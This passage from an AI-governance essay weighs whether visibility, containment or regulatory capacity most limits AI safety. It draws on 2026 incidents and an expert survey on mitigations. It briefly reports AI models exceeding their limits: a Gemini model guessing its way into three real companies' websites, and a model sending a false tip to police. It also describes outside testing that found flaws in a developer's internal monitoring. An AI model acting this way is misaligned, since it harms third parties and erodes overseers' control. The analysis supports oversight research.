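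This is probably the best evidence for the visibility branch, because people learned something new after outside access changed. Even preparing for a review exposed something the company's own search had overlooked. But it is only one case, and a careful second search might have found the same thing without METR. It is also evidence of better detection, seven months after the event, but not of prevented harm.

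OpenAI is a second example. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring system. METR found vulnerabilities in the historical version it examined. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected the system in use, but METR had not evaluated that claim. The short visit was therefore enough to find faults but not to confirm that OpenAI had fixed them.

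Google's conduct suggests that without such access, the public can be left to rely on journalists to learn of incidents. In a security test in May, its Gemini model guessed its way into three real companies' websites. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time, which may be why it saw no need to publish.

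### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators get much of their information from people inside the companies, so the rules on communication between them matter. In October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reports both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

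The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

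According to EconoTimes, the Wall Street Journal later reported that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with an outside safety researcher. The Journal also reported that OpenAI regarded Signal as unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not publicly said what information was involved.

Without knowing that, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished legitimate safety work or enforced a reasonable rule. The case shows that a developer and its safety staff could disagree badly about what the staff were allowed to tell an evaluator the company invited. It is not good evidence that OpenAI was hiding a danger, and it does not show that the researchers' contacts did any harm.

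In growth diagnostics terms, using informal channels might be a way to get round a constraint at the risk of one's job. That reading assumes the official channels were too narrow, which is part of the dispute. Stronger whistleblower protection would help if the company retaliated. Written terms on what evaluators may see, and how staff may send it to them, would help whichever account is right. OpenAI could put them in the contracts with outside assessors that it said in October it was finalising.

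### Can the authorities act?

The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June suggests that legal power is not always the scarce resource. Ordering a named product off the market takes little technical skill, but deciding when it can safely return takes a great deal.

The European Commission's experience is closer to a proper test, because its enforcement powers took effect on a known date and, within about a month, changed what the Commission did. It will take longer to learn whether they changed what developers do.

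AISI's staff are specialists, yet in this test they chose to connect a model with strong hacking abilities to the internet. The institute responded as a competent body should, by publishing its own account of the incident and no longer enabling internet access by default. But if one of the more experienced public evaluators could misjudge this, a new agency might well do worse.

Pay and waiting times would help show whether outside testing is limited by a shortage of skilled evaluators or by their lack of access. A government could compare what evaluators earn with what developers pay researchers of similar ability, and record how long evaluation jobs stay vacant and how long developers wait for outside tests. High pay and long waits would suggest that evaluators are scarce. If qualified evaluators were idle because companies denied them access, training more of them would do little good.

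The evidence so far most strongly supports putting visibility first, especially developers' ability to see what their own models are doing. Visibility improves quickly with effort, and it failed in several of the cases above, whereas better containment could sometimes have made up for the missing knowledge. This ranking is tentative because we only know about the incidents somebody noticed, and Anthropic appears so often partly because it has published so much about its own. The incidents were also far smaller than the harm the tree is meant to prevent. A much more capable model might do its damage before anybody could read a log, and then the obstacle would be missing knowledge, however good the monitoring.

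### Asking experts instead

A government could skip the diagnosis and ask experts which measures work best. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The experts rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures drawn from the literature would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, and chose the combinations they preferred. Eight measures did best when the ratings and choices were considered together.

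| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective, across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63–83% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% |
| Risk committees and similar governance | 59–79% |
| Limits that trigger a halt | 51–78% |
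| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

Four of the eight measures are ways for outsiders to learn what a company knows or does, so the experts broadly support the visibility diagnosis. But about 80% of the experts worked in universities or non-profit organisations, and only 8% in industry. People who study AI companies from outside may be more inclined to think outsiders need to see more. Security engineers at the companies might have ranked filtering higher.

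The ranking is also a poor guide to which measure should come first. A measure's score reflects how many experts thought it would work, not how well they thought it would work. If 90% thought incident reports would help a little and 55% thought a halt would prevent most disasters, incident reports would rank higher. With 76 respondents, gaps of a few points mean little. At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible, so feasibility does not narrow the list much either.

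More seriously, Uuk and colleagues note that the survey assumed each measure would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. That assumption removes most of the sequencing problem. In the terms of the two-period test, the experts estimated something close to vAB, the value of a measure with its companions in place, but a government choosing a first step needs vA, the measure's value alone. Third-party audits, for example, score well on the assumption that competent auditors and regulators exist, so a legislature that has neither could read the survey correctly and still choose the wrong measure to put first.

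The survey also predates the incidents of 2026. A new survey could ask the same people which measure would help most if it began next year, given governments' current staff and laws, and how their answer would change once that measure was in place. This would combine expert judgement with the method's main idea, and it would probably produce more disagreement than the first survey did.

### Rare disasters and moving constraints

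Economists can measure growth even though they disagree about what causes it, but AI safety has no agreed measure. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, summarises the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as finding only limited evidence on how well safeguards work in practice, and adds that media reports of incidents are an incomplete measure of harm. Counting incidents can also mislead a government about its own reforms. Anthropic's incident count rose from three to four because the company searched more thoroughly, and a law that improved monitoring everywhere would likewise make AI look more dangerous at first.

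Detection is easier to measure. An inspector could secretly plant 20 harmless violations in a company's systems and record how many the company's monitors found and how quickly. If they found 5 one year and 15 the next, visibility would have improved, regardless of any change in the number of real incidents. This would not show that the public was safer, because safety depends on what people do with the information.

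Catastrophes are too rare to provide much evidence about whether a safety measure works. Suppose a frontier model has a 2% chance of causing one each year, and a new measure either halves that to 1% or has no effect. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% if the measure works and 82% if it does not. Somebody who was 50% confident that the measure works should be only about 53% confident after a decade without a catastrophe. A government therefore has to learn mainly from near misses, which help only if they have the same causes as catastrophes. A model that sends a false tip while completing a dull task may have little in common with one that somebody is using to design a weapon.

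The constraint may also move before a government can act on the diagnosis. Within months of the incidents, AISI stopped enabling internet access and Anthropic cut off its internal evaluations. Anthropic also built tools that blocked all of the cases in its October report when it tried them. That is encouraging, but it is a weak test, because a tool built after an accident should at least stop that accident. Illinois, by comparison, allowed about 18 months between enacting its audit duty and starting it. A quick diagnosis is therefore more useful for decisions an agency can change every few months, such as which companies to question or which tests to run, than for writing a statute, because legislators have to guess what will be scarce when the statute takes effect.

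Finally, analysts may settle on the constraint they already work on, as happened with Bolivia's slow growth. Reactions to Anthropic's October report follow this pattern. Anthropic, which trains models, said it was modifying its training and improving containment. Conrad Stosz, an official at the AI oversight lab Transluce, welcomed the disclosure but said it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification", according to Bot Mutiny. The police wanted technology companies to keep false information away from law enforcement. Each could be right, since training, verification and containment are all plausible constraints.

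One safeguard is to have analysts say in advance what would change their minds. An analyst who thinks visibility is the obstacle should expect evaluators with full access to keep finding dangers that companies have missed. If evaluators had that access at several frontier developers for a year and found almost nothing new, it would be better to start with a different measure.
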